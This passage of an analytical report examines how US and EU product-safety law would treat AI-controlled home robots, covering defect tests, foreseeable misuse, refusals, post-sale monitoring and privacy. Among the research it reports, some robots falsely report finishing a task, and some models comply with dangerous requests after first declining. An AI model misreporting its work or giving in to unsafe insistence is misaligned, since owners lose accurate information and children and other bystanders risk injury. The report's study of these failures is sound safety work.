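The pattern of the defect means where it comes from and the conditions in which it appears. In the hot-pan example, the defect comes from the weights and appears in certain kitchens. The number of defective products is 10,000 if the CPSC counts every robot with those weights, and far smaller if it counts only robots that have already made the mistake. The first count seems right, for the same reason that a recall of the kite would cover every kite. The number may not matter much, because under the regulation a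 single defective product can be a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious or likely.

A risk is severe if the injury could be serious, if it is likely, or both. The CPSC lists severe burns among grievous bodily injuries. To judge how likely an injury is, the agency considers the injuries already reported, foreseeable use and misuse, and the people exposed, particularly children, the elderly and the handicapped. A toddler who can reach a pan handle but doesn't understand heat is highly vulnerable.

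The regulation sets no rate at which a mistake becomes a defect or a defect becomes a substantial hazard. The update makes an injury ten times as likely, but the source of the fault, the number of robots, the kind of burn and the age of the child stay the same. At 730 events a year, the CPSC would have a strong case. At 73, it would probably have a reasonable one, especially if the maker could fix the problem cheaply. At a rate of one in a billion, the fleet would have one event about every 14 years, and the agency would have little basis for acting even if someone noticed.

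Companies must also report an "unreasonable risk" of serious injury or death, under a separate provision that does not require a defect. A company should consider the state of the art, alternative designs and whether it could feasibly eliminate the risk when deciding whether that risk is unreasonable. An update that has made a robot more dangerous is harder to defend under this test, because the previous version is an alternative design that was already in use. The maker's best answer would be that the new version is safer in other ways, such as by dropping fewer knives, and it would need data to prove that.

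### The EU's safe product test

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation tests whether a product is safe, with no separate step for finding a defect. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with that use. Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. Any other product is dangerous. The regulation defines risk as a combination of how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, so the rate of hot-pan events is directly part of the test.

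Anyone assessing safety must consider the product's design, its effect on other products and the people who will use it, particularly children and older people. The regulation's reference to evolving, learning and predictive functions seems to cover even robots that finished learning before sale, since a model with fixed weights still predicts what to do next. But the regulation sets no method for assessing a predictive function and no limit on how often it may be wrong.

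The two systems also treat safer alternatives differently. In the United States, the maker's ability to go back to the old software counts against the maker. Under the EU regulation, a product is not considered dangerous merely because a higher level of safety is possible or a less risky product exists. An EU authority would therefore have to argue that 730 events a year is unacceptable in itself, though in practice it would surely mention the earlier 73 as well.

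If the robot counts as machinery, machinery law would probably cover a burn from a badly placed pan. That law requires makers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible, given the state of the art. This is stricter than requiring them to keep risks acceptable, and it makes the old software relevant again.

### How often current models fail

There do not seem to be any published figures for harm per task in ordinary homes. Researchers have instead measured how often models fail at set tasks, mostly in simulation.

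In many of the failures, the robot simply doesn't finish its task. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts at handling objects. In *X2Real* (2026), one robot model's success rate fell from 53.9% in conditions like those it was trained in to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. This drop is a concern for home robots because every home is unfamiliar to them at first.

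*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares three systems over 150 trials each. A vision-language-action model called π0.5 failed 125 times, 86 of them because it went for the wrong object. A system that plans its steps failed 77 times. The third, which checks its own work as it goes, failed four times, but in two of those it wrongly reported success. A regulator might worry more about those two failures than about many of π0.5's 125, because an owner who is told the job is done has no reason to check.

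Other researchers put a hazard in the scene and count how often the model does something dangerous. Alt gave six leading models eleven laboratory and household tasks with harmless instructions, such as clearing a knife off a board. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three models whose weights anyone can download accounted for the whole increase, reaching 80% to 90% with the arm. OpenAI's two models stayed at 10% or below throughout.

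The knife ended up in the toy box in 69 of the 120 runs in which a model controlled the robot step by step, compared with 4 of the 240 in which it gave a single answer. In 73% of all the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead. In 41%, it first declined and complied only when the user insisted, which raises the issue of foreseeable misuse.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, tested models that move a robot's arm directly. They built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware, fragile objects and table edges, and measured force and distance throughout each run. The best of the four models broke a hard safety limit in 21% of runs and the worst in 49%. Both performed worst in scenarios involving heat. An eighth of the best model's successful runs were unsafe, and a maker that counted only finished chores would have missed the danger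 in those runs.

A robot can create a hazard that remains after it finishes a task, such as a hot pan left within reach. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tested for this by having nine language models plan 243 household tasks in a text simulator and checking for hazards during and after each task. Even with safety guidance and a chance to revise its plan, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed only 78% of tasks safely. In 62% of its unsafe tasks, the hazard was one it left behind, such as an appliance still switched on.

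Models are also better at recognising a hazard than at dealing with it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of eleven models, given a written description of the scene, recognised about 92% of kitchen hazards when asked but corrected only about 60% while doing a chore. From camera images alone, it recognised about half and corrected a third. The models in both studies are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

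A robot can also be dangerous or useless by doing too much. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a simulated robot and the connected devices in a house, then set off alarms with various causes. The best model fully succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks. The models failed by doing something they shouldn't have more than twice as often as they failed by missing a necessary action. Some turned off the stove before checking whether anything was wrong.

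These percentages can't be used directly in the hot-pan example, because the researchers put a hazard in nearly every dangerous scenario, and most real kitchen tasks don't contain one. If one task in 1,000 gave the robot a real opportunity to leave something hot within reach, and it got 10% of those wrong, the fleet would have about 7,300 events a year, ten times the figure after the update. At the same error rate, one event per million tasks would require such opportunities to arise only once in 100,000 tasks. The example's base rate may therefore be too low for current models, although a finished product should have safeguards that most of these tests left out.

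### "Humans do worse" and "no product is perfect"

A maker accused of selling a defective robot might reply that parents also leave hot pans within reach. If people did so once in 10,000 tasks, they would cause 7,300 events over the same 73 million tasks, and even the updated robots would prevent nine-tenths of them. The CPSC could count that benefit as part of the robot's usefulness. But the maker would first have to find the human rate, which is difficult because injury statistics include burns but not the pans that people put down safely.

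Even with good data, this reply is only a partial defence. Under its criteria for unreasonable risk, the CPSC compares a product with alternative designs and other products, not with a parent. Even if the updated robot is ten times safer than a parent, it may be ten times more dangerous than it was before the update. A comparison with people is therefore a better argument against removing the robots from homes than against requiring the maker to repair them. Correcting a mistake is also much easier in robots than in people, because one update can fix it in 10,000 kitchens.

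*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday environments are so varied that any trained robot will eventually make mistakes, however much data its developer used. A maker is also likely to reply that no product is perfect, and the law does tolerate some risk, as the knife example shows. But a maker that knows its model will sometimes be wrong can also foresee the harm, which is a reason to add safeguards around the model.

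Recent work suggests such safeguards can reduce harm with little delay. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a real robot arm. Without extra protection, the models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs, though some tasks involved harmful requests or planted instructions. In one ordinary task, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The researchers then gave the models a written safety policy and added a second model to check the task, each action and certain irreversible steps such as opening the gripper. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11% to zero, it completed slightly more tasks safely, and each run took less than 2% longer.

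This weakens the argument that a useful robot must sometimes make dangerous mistakes, at least for the better models. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, still caused or risked harm in 13% of simulated runs with the same protection. Zhu and colleagues' result also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra had become safe enough for 10,000 homes. They recorded no harm in 276 runs, but a true harm rate of about 1% could still produce that result, even if the runs were independent. That rate would be about 10,000 times the example's starting rate.

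## Foreseeable misuse when instructions are given in ordinary language

When a home robot hurts someone, its maker may argue that the owner misused it. That argument is easiest to judge when a product has few intended uses. A ladder is meant for climbing, for example, so laying it between two roofs as a bridge is plainly misuse. The intended uses of a robot that takes spoken requests are much harder to list, because its maker invites the owner to ask for almost anything.

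### Careless users in court

US tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, distinguishes misuse that a maker could not have foreseen from use that was only unreasonable. In *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, Adler and Popper (2019) explain that unforeseeable misuse can reduce or defeat a claim, particularly when it was so extraordinary that a court treats it as the real cause of the injury. Careless but predictable use doesn't necessarily have that effect. One of their examples is cutting tall weeds with a lawn mower, which makers can predict even though they don't intend it.

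A user's carelessness can still reduce or eliminate the damages they recover. In a case about sauna equipment, a federal appeals court upheld a reduction in damages because the user had been 35% negligent. As of 2019, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still applied an older rule that can leave a negligent claimant with nothing.

### Careless users and the CPSC

The CPSC decides whether a product is safe enough to stay in people's homes, so it has less reason to care who was at fault in a particular accident. Adler, who was a CPSC commissioner when their article appeared, and Popper, a law professor, argue that the agency may act against any reasonably foreseeable misuse, even by careless people, as long as the remedy does not unduly raise the product's price or reduce its usefulness. They reason that redesigning a product is much easier than changing the people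 who use it.

Many safety rules already assume that people will sometimes be careless. Child-resistant caps protect children whose carers left poison within reach. In the early 1990s, infants in baby walkers were falling down stairs, and one commissioner opposed regulation because parents could prevent over 40,000 accidents a year by closing a door or using a gate. Makers then added plastic skids that stopped the walker when a wheel went over a step. According to Adler and Popper, this inexpensive change almost eliminated the hazard without requiring parents to be more careful.

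The court decision in *Southland Mower Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) also supports the broad view. A mower company argued that the agency could not regulate a risk that consumers had chosen to take. The court held that Congress wanted injuries from foreseeable misuse to count, including injuries to people who had removed a mower's safety shield.

The history of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives some support to those who argue that the Act doesn't cover foreseeable misuse. The Senate's bill defined "use" to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Congress adopted the House's version, which had no such definition. Adler and Popper answer that the two chambers bargained over which products the agency would regulate and never disagreed about misuse. That seems plausible, and the *Southland Mower* ruling makes the omission less important.

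### The narrower view and the 2006 amendment

Adler and Popper reject the view that a product has no defect if it injures people only when they ignore its instructions, and that the company therefore has nothing to report or recall. A robot maker could make this argument whenever an owner had asked for something the manual advised against.

Supporters of the narrower view can point to 2006, when the CPSC amended its defect regulation to add consumer misuse, and how foreseeable that misuse is, to the factors it weighs. The commissioners approved the change by two votes to one. Of the 14 comments they received, eight supported it and six opposed it.

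In its *Comments to the Consumer Product Safety Commission on “Substantial Product Hazard Reports”*, Consumer Reports objected that the amendment would make the duty to report less clear and leave businesses, instead of the agency, to weigh the factors. A company might decide its customers were at fault and not report. The Consumer Product Safety Commission replied that its staff already considered misuse, and that no single factor could cancel the duty to report if the others reasonably pointed to a defect. The amendment therefore changed little on paper, but Consumer Reports was right that the company makes the first judgement.

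Hal Stratton, then the agency's chairman, expected more of consumers than Adler and Popper do. In a statement attached to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Record of Commission Action* (2006), he wrote that adults must bear some responsibility for their own behaviour and that sellers need not design against conduct that is too unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid. He used an example from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, in which a student climbs the bars on the back of an oak chair to reach a high shelf, and the chair tips over and seriously injures him. Under the Restatement, the chair is not defective.

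The chair's maker could have prevented the student's fall only by designing a different chair. If the student asks a robot to hold him up to the shelf, the robot can refuse, which adds nothing to the cost of its parts. A robot maker will therefore find it harder to argue that preventing the misuse was too expensive, although a robot that also refuses safe requests is less useful.

### European and international definitions

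The EU's Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use not intended in the instructions, but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, has almost the same definition but refers to use not intended by the supplier. It adds that predictable behaviour includes that of children, older people and people with disabilities.

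The AI Act defines misuse in relation to the system's intended purpose, which depends partly on the maker's advertising. A company that shows its robot cooking in a promotional video would struggle to claim that it meant the robot only for laundry. The Act also counts misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This would include misuse that results when a robot takes instructions from a smart speaker or an AI agent that runs the household calendar. The Act's risk-management requirements, which are due to become part of machinery law, cover foreseeable misuse.

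None of these definitions includes a threshold for how common a behaviour must be to count as predictable. The question is easier to answer for a large fleet. If one household in 1,000 asks its robot to lift a person once a year, a maker's 10,000 robots will receive about ten such requests a year. The maker should expect these requests, even though each one may seem bizarre on its own.

### Warnings, refusals and physical limits

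A robot's refusal to follow a dangerous instruction is difficult to place in the usual order of safe design first, safeguards second and warnings last. It is part of the design, but it works only if the model recognises the danger each time. A physical limit, such as a cap on force, works even when the model misunderstands the instruction. But a force cap would not stop a robot from handing hot coffee to a toddler, because that takes no more force than handing it to an adult.

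| Case | Example | Foreseeable? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous command | "Turn the heat up" while a pan is on the hob | Yes, as ordinary use | A question before acting |
| Child giving orders | "Throw me in the air" | Yes | Refusal, with limits on force and lifting |
| Task the robot does badly | Helping a frail person out of the bath | Yes, if the maker's claims or the robot's abilities invite it | Refusal until tests show it can do the task |
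| Request to harm someone | Taking away a relative's walking frame | Usually | Refusal, with limits on force |
| Intruder in control | A stranger moves the robot through a security flaw | Yes | Secure software, with physical limits it cannot change |

An ambiguous command is hardly misuse, because the maker sold a robot that understands ordinary speech, and ordinary speech is often vague. A warning to speak clearly would do little, since people who give vague instructions usually think they have been clear. The robot should ask what the owner means or choose an action it can easily undo. Asking about everything would make it tiresome, so the maker has to decide which mistakes are serious enough to justify a question.

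Children will give orders to any robot that obeys speech, including one designed for adults but used in a family home. Guide 51 expressly includes children's behaviour in its definition of foreseeable misuse. A robot could try to recognise who is speaking, but recognition can fail. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children. A safer design would refuse dangerous actions whoever asked, and would require an adult's code for actions such as using the hob or opening the front door.

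It is foreseeable that owners will ask for tasks the robot does badly, partly because they have no good way of knowing which tasks those are. The robot's abilities may also change with each update. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the example of shoes marketed for long-distance running that could injure muscles or tendons when used that way. It considers the shoes defective because of their labelling and marketing. A maker that advertises help with "any chore" takes a similar risk. The maker has test results for each skill, so it can block tasks that the robot often fails and that could injure someone, or pass them to a teleoperator. A warning is enough for tasks where failure would injure no one, such as folding towels.

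Requests to harm someone are the hardest to classify under American law. A court might treat a deliberate assault as so extraordinary that the user alone is responsible. Adler and Popper also accept limits, and think small children who mistook toxic laundry packets for sweets deserve more protection than teenagers who ate them as a dare. But someone whose abusive partner tells a robot to hurt them did not choose the risk, as those teenagers did. Azeem and colleagues point out that people already often use household technology for abuse, so a maker can predict that some will try it with a robot. A warning would not help, because the person who reads it is the one who intends the harm. The robot has to refuse, and limits on its force should reduce the injury if it doesn't.

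Attacks by intruders are just as foreseeable as misuse by users, though "misuse" is a poor word for them because an intruder is not a user. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models. The papers describe weaknesses in the models, in the robots' own software and in the cloud services and networks they rely on. *SoK* treats physical harm as a possible consequence of all of these. The evidence comes from research, not from injuries in homes, but it is public, so a maker can't plausibly say that nobody had thought of the hazard.

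The Machinery Regulation expressly requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the risks call for it. In the United States, the CPSC would have to assess a security flaw under its general test for a defect. The model's refusals may not help, since an intruder might bypass the model. Makers therefore need secure software and limits on force and speed that no remote command can raise. They also have separate duties to report security flaws.

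### How models respond to dangerous requests

Refusal is the main remedy in three of the five cases, and it works only if models refuse reliably. Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms, then asked it whether each task on a list was acceptable and how difficult it would be. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, including theft, blackmail and intimidation. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated ten of these acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one.

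All four models accepted an instruction to move someone's mobility aids out of reach without permission. The models were also much better at rejecting an offence when the instruction named it than when the instruction described it, and people who want a robot to do something terrible are unlikely to use the legal name for it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

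The researchers ran each prompt once and treated a single failure as proof that a system was unsafe. That is much stricter than product safety law, which weighs how likely and how severe an injury is. They also failed any model that rated a harmful task "feasible", even in a version of the test that asked only about difficulty. A model could answer that question honestly and still refuse to act, so the acceptance figures are more informative. No robot moved in the experiment, and the models are now three years old.

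The study, published in a journal in 2025, also found discrimination in an older version of GPT-3.5 and a small model called Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one to help carry a heavy box, and it did the same for cooking dinner, whatever the disability. Most behaviour of this kind is outside the CPSC's remit because it causes no physical injury. But GPT-3.5 also rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy collaborators, and Azeem and colleagues argue that this could make physical work with a robot unsafe. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports the researchers' call for independent safety certification, like that in aviation or medicine.

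Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test a model's judgement of ordinary danger more broadly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which draws on hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices. The researchers used AI models to add hazards to the photographs and write instructions for each scene. The model must judge whether each of the 2,273 actions or instructions in the evaluation set is undesirable. The researchers then gave models written rules of behaviour, which they call constitutions. With the best rules, the models' judgements matched the correct labels 84.3% of the time. Many of those labels came from human votes.

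One of the benchmark's scenarios closely resembles the Restatement's chair example. A 68-year-old woman can't reach the top shelf of her closet, and the instruction is to stand on the very edge or top of a chair. The scenario is in the part of the benchmark that draws on hospital injury reports, so people may regularly do what the Restatement considers too unreasonable to design against.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, takes its injury scenarios from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which the CPSC runs using reports from about 100 US hospitals. A robot maker can therefore learn from the regulator's records how people hurt themselves at home, and will have trouble calling a common type of accident in them unforeseeable.

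A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers some of the remedies in the table. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, flags impossible tasks and requests human help. Google's robot models are also designed to stop when someone enters their working area. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a maker should not rely on it alone to protect a child from a robot's arm.

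The newest results suggest that even leading models have difficulty judging a scene. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences, set in 844 visual scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the general models compared, but its decisions were completely correct in only 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. These figures are not accident rates, because a partly wrong decision is not always dangerous, but they do show that a maker can't assume the model has judged a hazard correctly.

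Refusing openly harmful requests is probably the easier part of the problem. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other AI with physical bodies, argues that models must also recognise physical risks when the instruction sounds harmless. Alt's results with harmless instructions support this. They also show that models often gave in when the user insisted after a refusal. People can be expected to repeat a refused request, so a refusal that gives way on the second attempt is a poor safeguard. Some people will also deliberately try to get around a robot's safeguards, and researchers have shown that this can work.

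Zhu and colleagues found that a separate check on the robot's actions can help, but the results still support backing a refusal with a physical limit wherever possible. Where no such limit is possible, as with the hot coffee, the maker depends on the model's judgement and should test it with the requests people actually make.

### Whether terms of service can shift the risk

A maker might try to deal with foreseeable misuse through a contract that requires the owner to supervise the robot at all times, keep children away from it and accept responsibility for every instruction.

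Terms like these would have little effect on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The agency never agreed to them, and they don't make the robot any safer. At most they count as warnings, though a maker needs adequate ones. For example, the agency considers a power tool without adequate instructions defective even if nobody has reported an injury.

In court, terms of service help a maker somewhat more. An owner who ignored a clear instruction may recover less, as the sauna user did. But a Texas court held in 1977, in *Magic Chef, Inc. v. Sibley*, that a use is not misuse merely because the maker intended a different one. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court added that a maker must adopt a safer design where it reasonably can, if a warning would still leave a substantial danger. The Restatement says that disclaimers and waivers do not bar claims for personal injury caused by new products, and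 EU product liability law also stops makers from excluding such claims by contract. Some people a robot might injure, such as a visiting child, will not have agreed to the terms at all.

Many owners won't read the terms. Adler and Popper cite a review of about 400 articles that found no scientific evidence that warning labels on products measurably improve safety. They call issuing warnings and then blaming people who miss them "warn and scorn". A robot could do better than a label by giving its warning aloud when someone makes a risky request. The warning would then reach the right person at the right time, though it would not help a young child.

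Detailed terms can also work against the maker. A clause that forbids owners from having the robot lift people is good evidence that the maker expected them to try. If hundreds of owners then ask to be lifted and the robots log those requests, the maker will find it very hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

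## Monitoring robots after sale

A connected robot can send its maker a record of a hard bump within minutes, along with the video and motor commands that led up to it, whereas the maker of a toaster usually learns of a fault when a customer complains. The robot's logs can also show what its owner asked for and how the robot responded.

### What a maker can see

Gong and colleagues count telemetry, the data a robot automatically sends back, as part of the remote infrastructure that supports robots running on foundation models. There seem to be no detailed public accounts of what home humanoids record, but their sensors and software could record at least the following.

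| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The robot hit a person or an object | Gentle contact, or which of the two it hit |
| Force-limit stop | An arm pushed or gripped too hard | Harm that takes little force |
| Safety-filter intervention | The model chose an action that a separate check blocked | Hazards the filter does not recognise |
| Teleoperator takeover | The robot got stuck, or an operator saw danger | Mistakes that nobody was watching |
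| Complaint | Injury or fright, including after the robot has left the room | Owners who notice nothing or never write |

Every record also needs the version of each model, including any model in the cloud, and a note of whether a teleoperator was in control. Without the version, the maker can't tell whether an update caused a problem or fixed it.

Suppose a robot bumps into something in a hallway. A spike in its joint sensors makes it save and upload the few seconds of video, commands and readings before and after the impact. A reviewer watches the clip and decides whether the robot hit a child, a dog or a door. Engineers then search for similar events, count them by model version and try to reproduce them in simulation or a test home. The maker has a finding once it knows what the robot does wrong, under what conditions, how often, and how badly it could hurt someone.

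The counts are easy to misread. If teleoperator takeovers double in the week after an update, the new model may be worse, but the maker may also have told its operators to step in sooner, or owners may have cooked more over a holiday. Dividing takeovers by the number of tasks helps account for the extra cooking. Comparing the updated robots with robots still on the old version, in the same week and with the same operators, helps account for both the extra cooking and the change in instructions.

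If a robot left a hot pan within a toddler's reach, none of the usual alarms would go off, and the log would show a finished chore. To find such events, the maker could have another model check the robot's camera images at the end of each task. In the example, 10,000 robots do 200,000 tasks a day and, after the bad update, leave about two pans a day within reach. If the checking model wrongly flags one task in 1,000, human reviewers would have to look through 200 false alarms a day to find those two pans, which is tedious but feasible. If they instead checked a random 1% of tasks, they would find a real event about once every 50 days.

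### What the law requires

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), requires makers to give consumers a way to report accidents and safety problems, investigate those reports, and keep an internal register of complaints. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the register must also include accident information, recalls and other corrective measures. Makers must delete personal data such as names and addresses from the register within five years.

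These duties will rarely apply to a home humanoid. The General Product Safety Regulation does not impose them on products that have specific requirements under EU laws such as those on machinery or radio equipment, and a connected robot will normally fall under at least one of these. The general requirement to be safe still applies to risks those laws do not cover, and the European Commission gives the example of self-learning in low-voltage devices. An authority could therefore find a robot's learning unsafe under the regulation, even though the maker had no duty under it to keep a complaints register.

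The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require makers and importers of robots that count as machinery to test samples of those already on the market "when deemed appropriate" given the risks, and to keep a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls "if necessary". Both phrases allow a company to decide that it needs to do little. The General Product Safety Regulation does not require sample testing, although the 2001 directive it replaced did, and the British regulations based on that directive still require it where reasonable.

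Sample testing suits faults that vary between units. Testing 20 robots in a laboratory kitchen may reveal a bad batch of batteries, but if all 20 run the same model weights, they will tend to make the same mistakes there. To find the model's faults, the maker needs to vary the homes and tasks more than the robots.

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closer to fleet monitoring. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write a monitoring plan and to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. For machinery, the equivalent duty will come from rules that the Digital Omnibus requires by August 2028, and it will apply only to high-risk AI. A maker that puts its robot's safety functions in simple circuits may therefore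 never have to write a monitoring plan for the model that controls the robot's other actions, such as where it puts a pan.

US law imposes no general duty on companies to monitor ordinary household products after sale. A company must report certain hazards it learns about, and the CPSC may treat the company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care, but no federal rule requires it to install sensors or analyse logs. Selling a robot that records little is a poor strategy for the maker, although these rules give a cautious lawyer some reason to prefer it. The maker would have no data to show that an accident was an isolated event or that a teleoperator caused it.

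American tort law is not much more demanding. The Restatement of Torts considers constant monitoring too burdensome for most products, with prescription drugs as the main exception. That reasoning is less convincing for a robot that already sends data to its manufacturer. A company that trains its robots on recordings from people's kitchens would struggle to argue that checking the same recordings for burns is too burdensome.

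### How many clean tasks are enough

If a robot completes many tasks, *n*, without leaving a hot pan within reach, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate of this failure is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that each task has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* tasks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*np*) and equals 5% when *np* is about 3.

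The maker needs 3 million tasks without an incident to rule out an incident rate above one in a million tasks. How long this takes at 20 tasks a day per robot depends on the number of robots.

| Robots | Tasks a day | Days to reach 3 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test robots | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 500 robots (5% of the fleet) | 10,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 robots (the full fleet) | 200,000 | 15 |

Testing before sale can catch common failures, but evidence about very rare ones has to come mostly from real use. A maker with 100 test robots would need about four years to match the amount of use its customers' robots get in about two weeks.

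This test is also hard to pass. A robot that fails on average once in a million tasks would have about three failures in 3 million and would pass only 5% of the time. Even a robot that fails once in 4 million tasks would pass slightly less than half the time. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the failure rate is above one in a million, and the maker must estimate the rate from the failures it has seen.

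By counting near misses, the maker can detect the same hazard much sooner than by counting injuries, and without anyone having to be hurt. In the example, one misplaced pan in 50 burns a child, so the corresponding injury rate is one in 50 million tasks. To rule out that rate by counting burns alone, the fleet would need to complete 150 million tasks without a burn, which would take just over two years.

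### Releasing an update in stages

A maker can send an update to a small part of the fleet first. If 500 robots receive the bad update and do 300,000 tasks in 30 days, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce three misplaced pans on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

One event is weak evidence that the update is bad. Even if the new version still fails only once in a million tasks, there is a 26% chance of at least one event in those 30 days. Exactly one event is slightly more likely at that rate than at the higher one. The maker has to decide how many events should stop the release.

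| Events that stop the release | Chance of stopping the bad update | Chance of stopping an update no worse than the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.4% |

Stopping after one event seems right when the failure can badly burn a child and a false alarm would cause a delay of a few weeks. If the failure only breaks plates, a maker could reasonably wait for two or three events.

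The full fleet would reveal the bad update much faster, with a 95% chance of an event in the first day and a half. But a staged release limits the harm while people work out what has happened. If the maker takes a week to review the first event and withdraw the update, the full fleet would leave about 14 more pans within reach, while the 500 robots would probably leave one or none.

### When the assumptions fail

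These calculations assume that the maker notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, it needs 30 million tasks with no detected failure instead of 3 million, which would take the full fleet 150 days. The chance that the staged release reveals the bad update within 30 days falls from 95% to 26%. The maker can estimate its detection rate by setting up hazards in test homes and counting how many its system flags.

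The calculations also assume that tasks are independent, but failures may cluster in certain homes. Suppose the robot misplaces pans only in kitchens with a particular layout, found in one home in 100. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 test homes has that layout, and then even ten years of testing in them would not reveal the problem. If the layout exists in only one home in 1,000 and causes all the failures, the staged release has about a 39% chance of revealing the bad update, because most groups of 500 homes would not include a home with that layout.

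Choosing the 500 homes at random avoids the bias of relying on employees and enthusiastic volunteers, who may have fewer small children than other customers or may tidy up before the robot starts. The maker can then add homes with toddlers or unusual kitchens. It also can't learn much from a month in summer about how the robot will behave around seasonal hazards such as Christmas candles.

A clean record is evidence only about the version of the model that produced it. If the maker changes the movement model every week, the full fleet completes only 1.4 million tasks on each version, enough to rule out failure rates above about two in a million. Earlier results are still useful if the change was small, but the maker needs a reason to believe that it didn't affect how the robot handles hot pans, because retraining a network can change behaviour that its developers didn't intend to change.

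### Privacy in the home

Video is often the most useful record of an accident, but a robot that follows its owner from room to room could film nearly everything the household does. Gong and colleagues warn that privacy failures in these robots can expose people's homes, identities, preferences and habits. They also note that earlier reviews paid less attention to privacy than to security.

EU data protection law lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Preventing burns is a good reason to save a short clip of a hot pan, but a weak reason to upload a whole evening of video from the living room. In the United States, the rules vary by state. California generally requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. An owner who accepts the maker's terms does not consent on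 behalf of a visiting friend or a cleaner.

Much of the monitoring can happen on the robot. It can analyse its own video, send the maker a count of events, and upload a few seconds of video around each serious event, with the sound removed and faces blurred. A reviewer can still tell that a blurred figure is the height of a toddler, which may be all they need to know. The robot could also store encrypted video for a few weeks before deleting it. If the maker discovers a new hazard, it can send its robots a new detector that searches the stored video without uploading it.

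Running the detector on the robot requires enough storage and computing power, and the detector may be worse than one in a data centre. Asking permission to upload clips may also bias the evidence, since parents of small children could be especially likely to refuse. A misplaced pan is most dangerous in their homes, so the maker should at least record how many such households it cannot observe.

### Offline robots and harms that sensors miss

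Some robots will be offline because of poor Wi-Fi or because their owners disconnected them, perhaps for privacy. They send no records and may be running an old version of the foundation model. A maker that counts missing records as safe operation will underestimate the failure rate.

An offline robot can store its records and upload them when it reconnects. It should also keep a protected log of serious events that an owner or investigator can retrieve after an accident. For riskier tasks, the maker could require a recent connection, so that a robot offline for a month can still fold towels but can't use the hob. Owners may reasonably object to losing a feature they paid for, and the maker should tell them about any limit before they buy.

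Other harms do not show up in the robot's data even when it is online. Someone may become ill from chicken that the robot left on the worktop for too long, or trip an hour later over a box it moved. The European Commission says a product should also not cause anxiety or poor sleep. A robot that patrols the hallway at night could cause both while its sensor readings stay within their normal range.

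Some harms don't show up in the robot's logs, so the maker has to ask people about them. The robot could invite its owner to report problems by speaking to it, which is easier than finding a form on a website. The maker could also survey a random sample of households after each major update, including people who live with the robot but didn't buy it. The robot could find some problems itself by checking again later, for example by returning to the kitchen ten minutes after cooking to look for food and hot cookware. These methods won't catch everything, but the surveys would help the maker estimate how much its logs miss.

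### What the CPSC can see for itself

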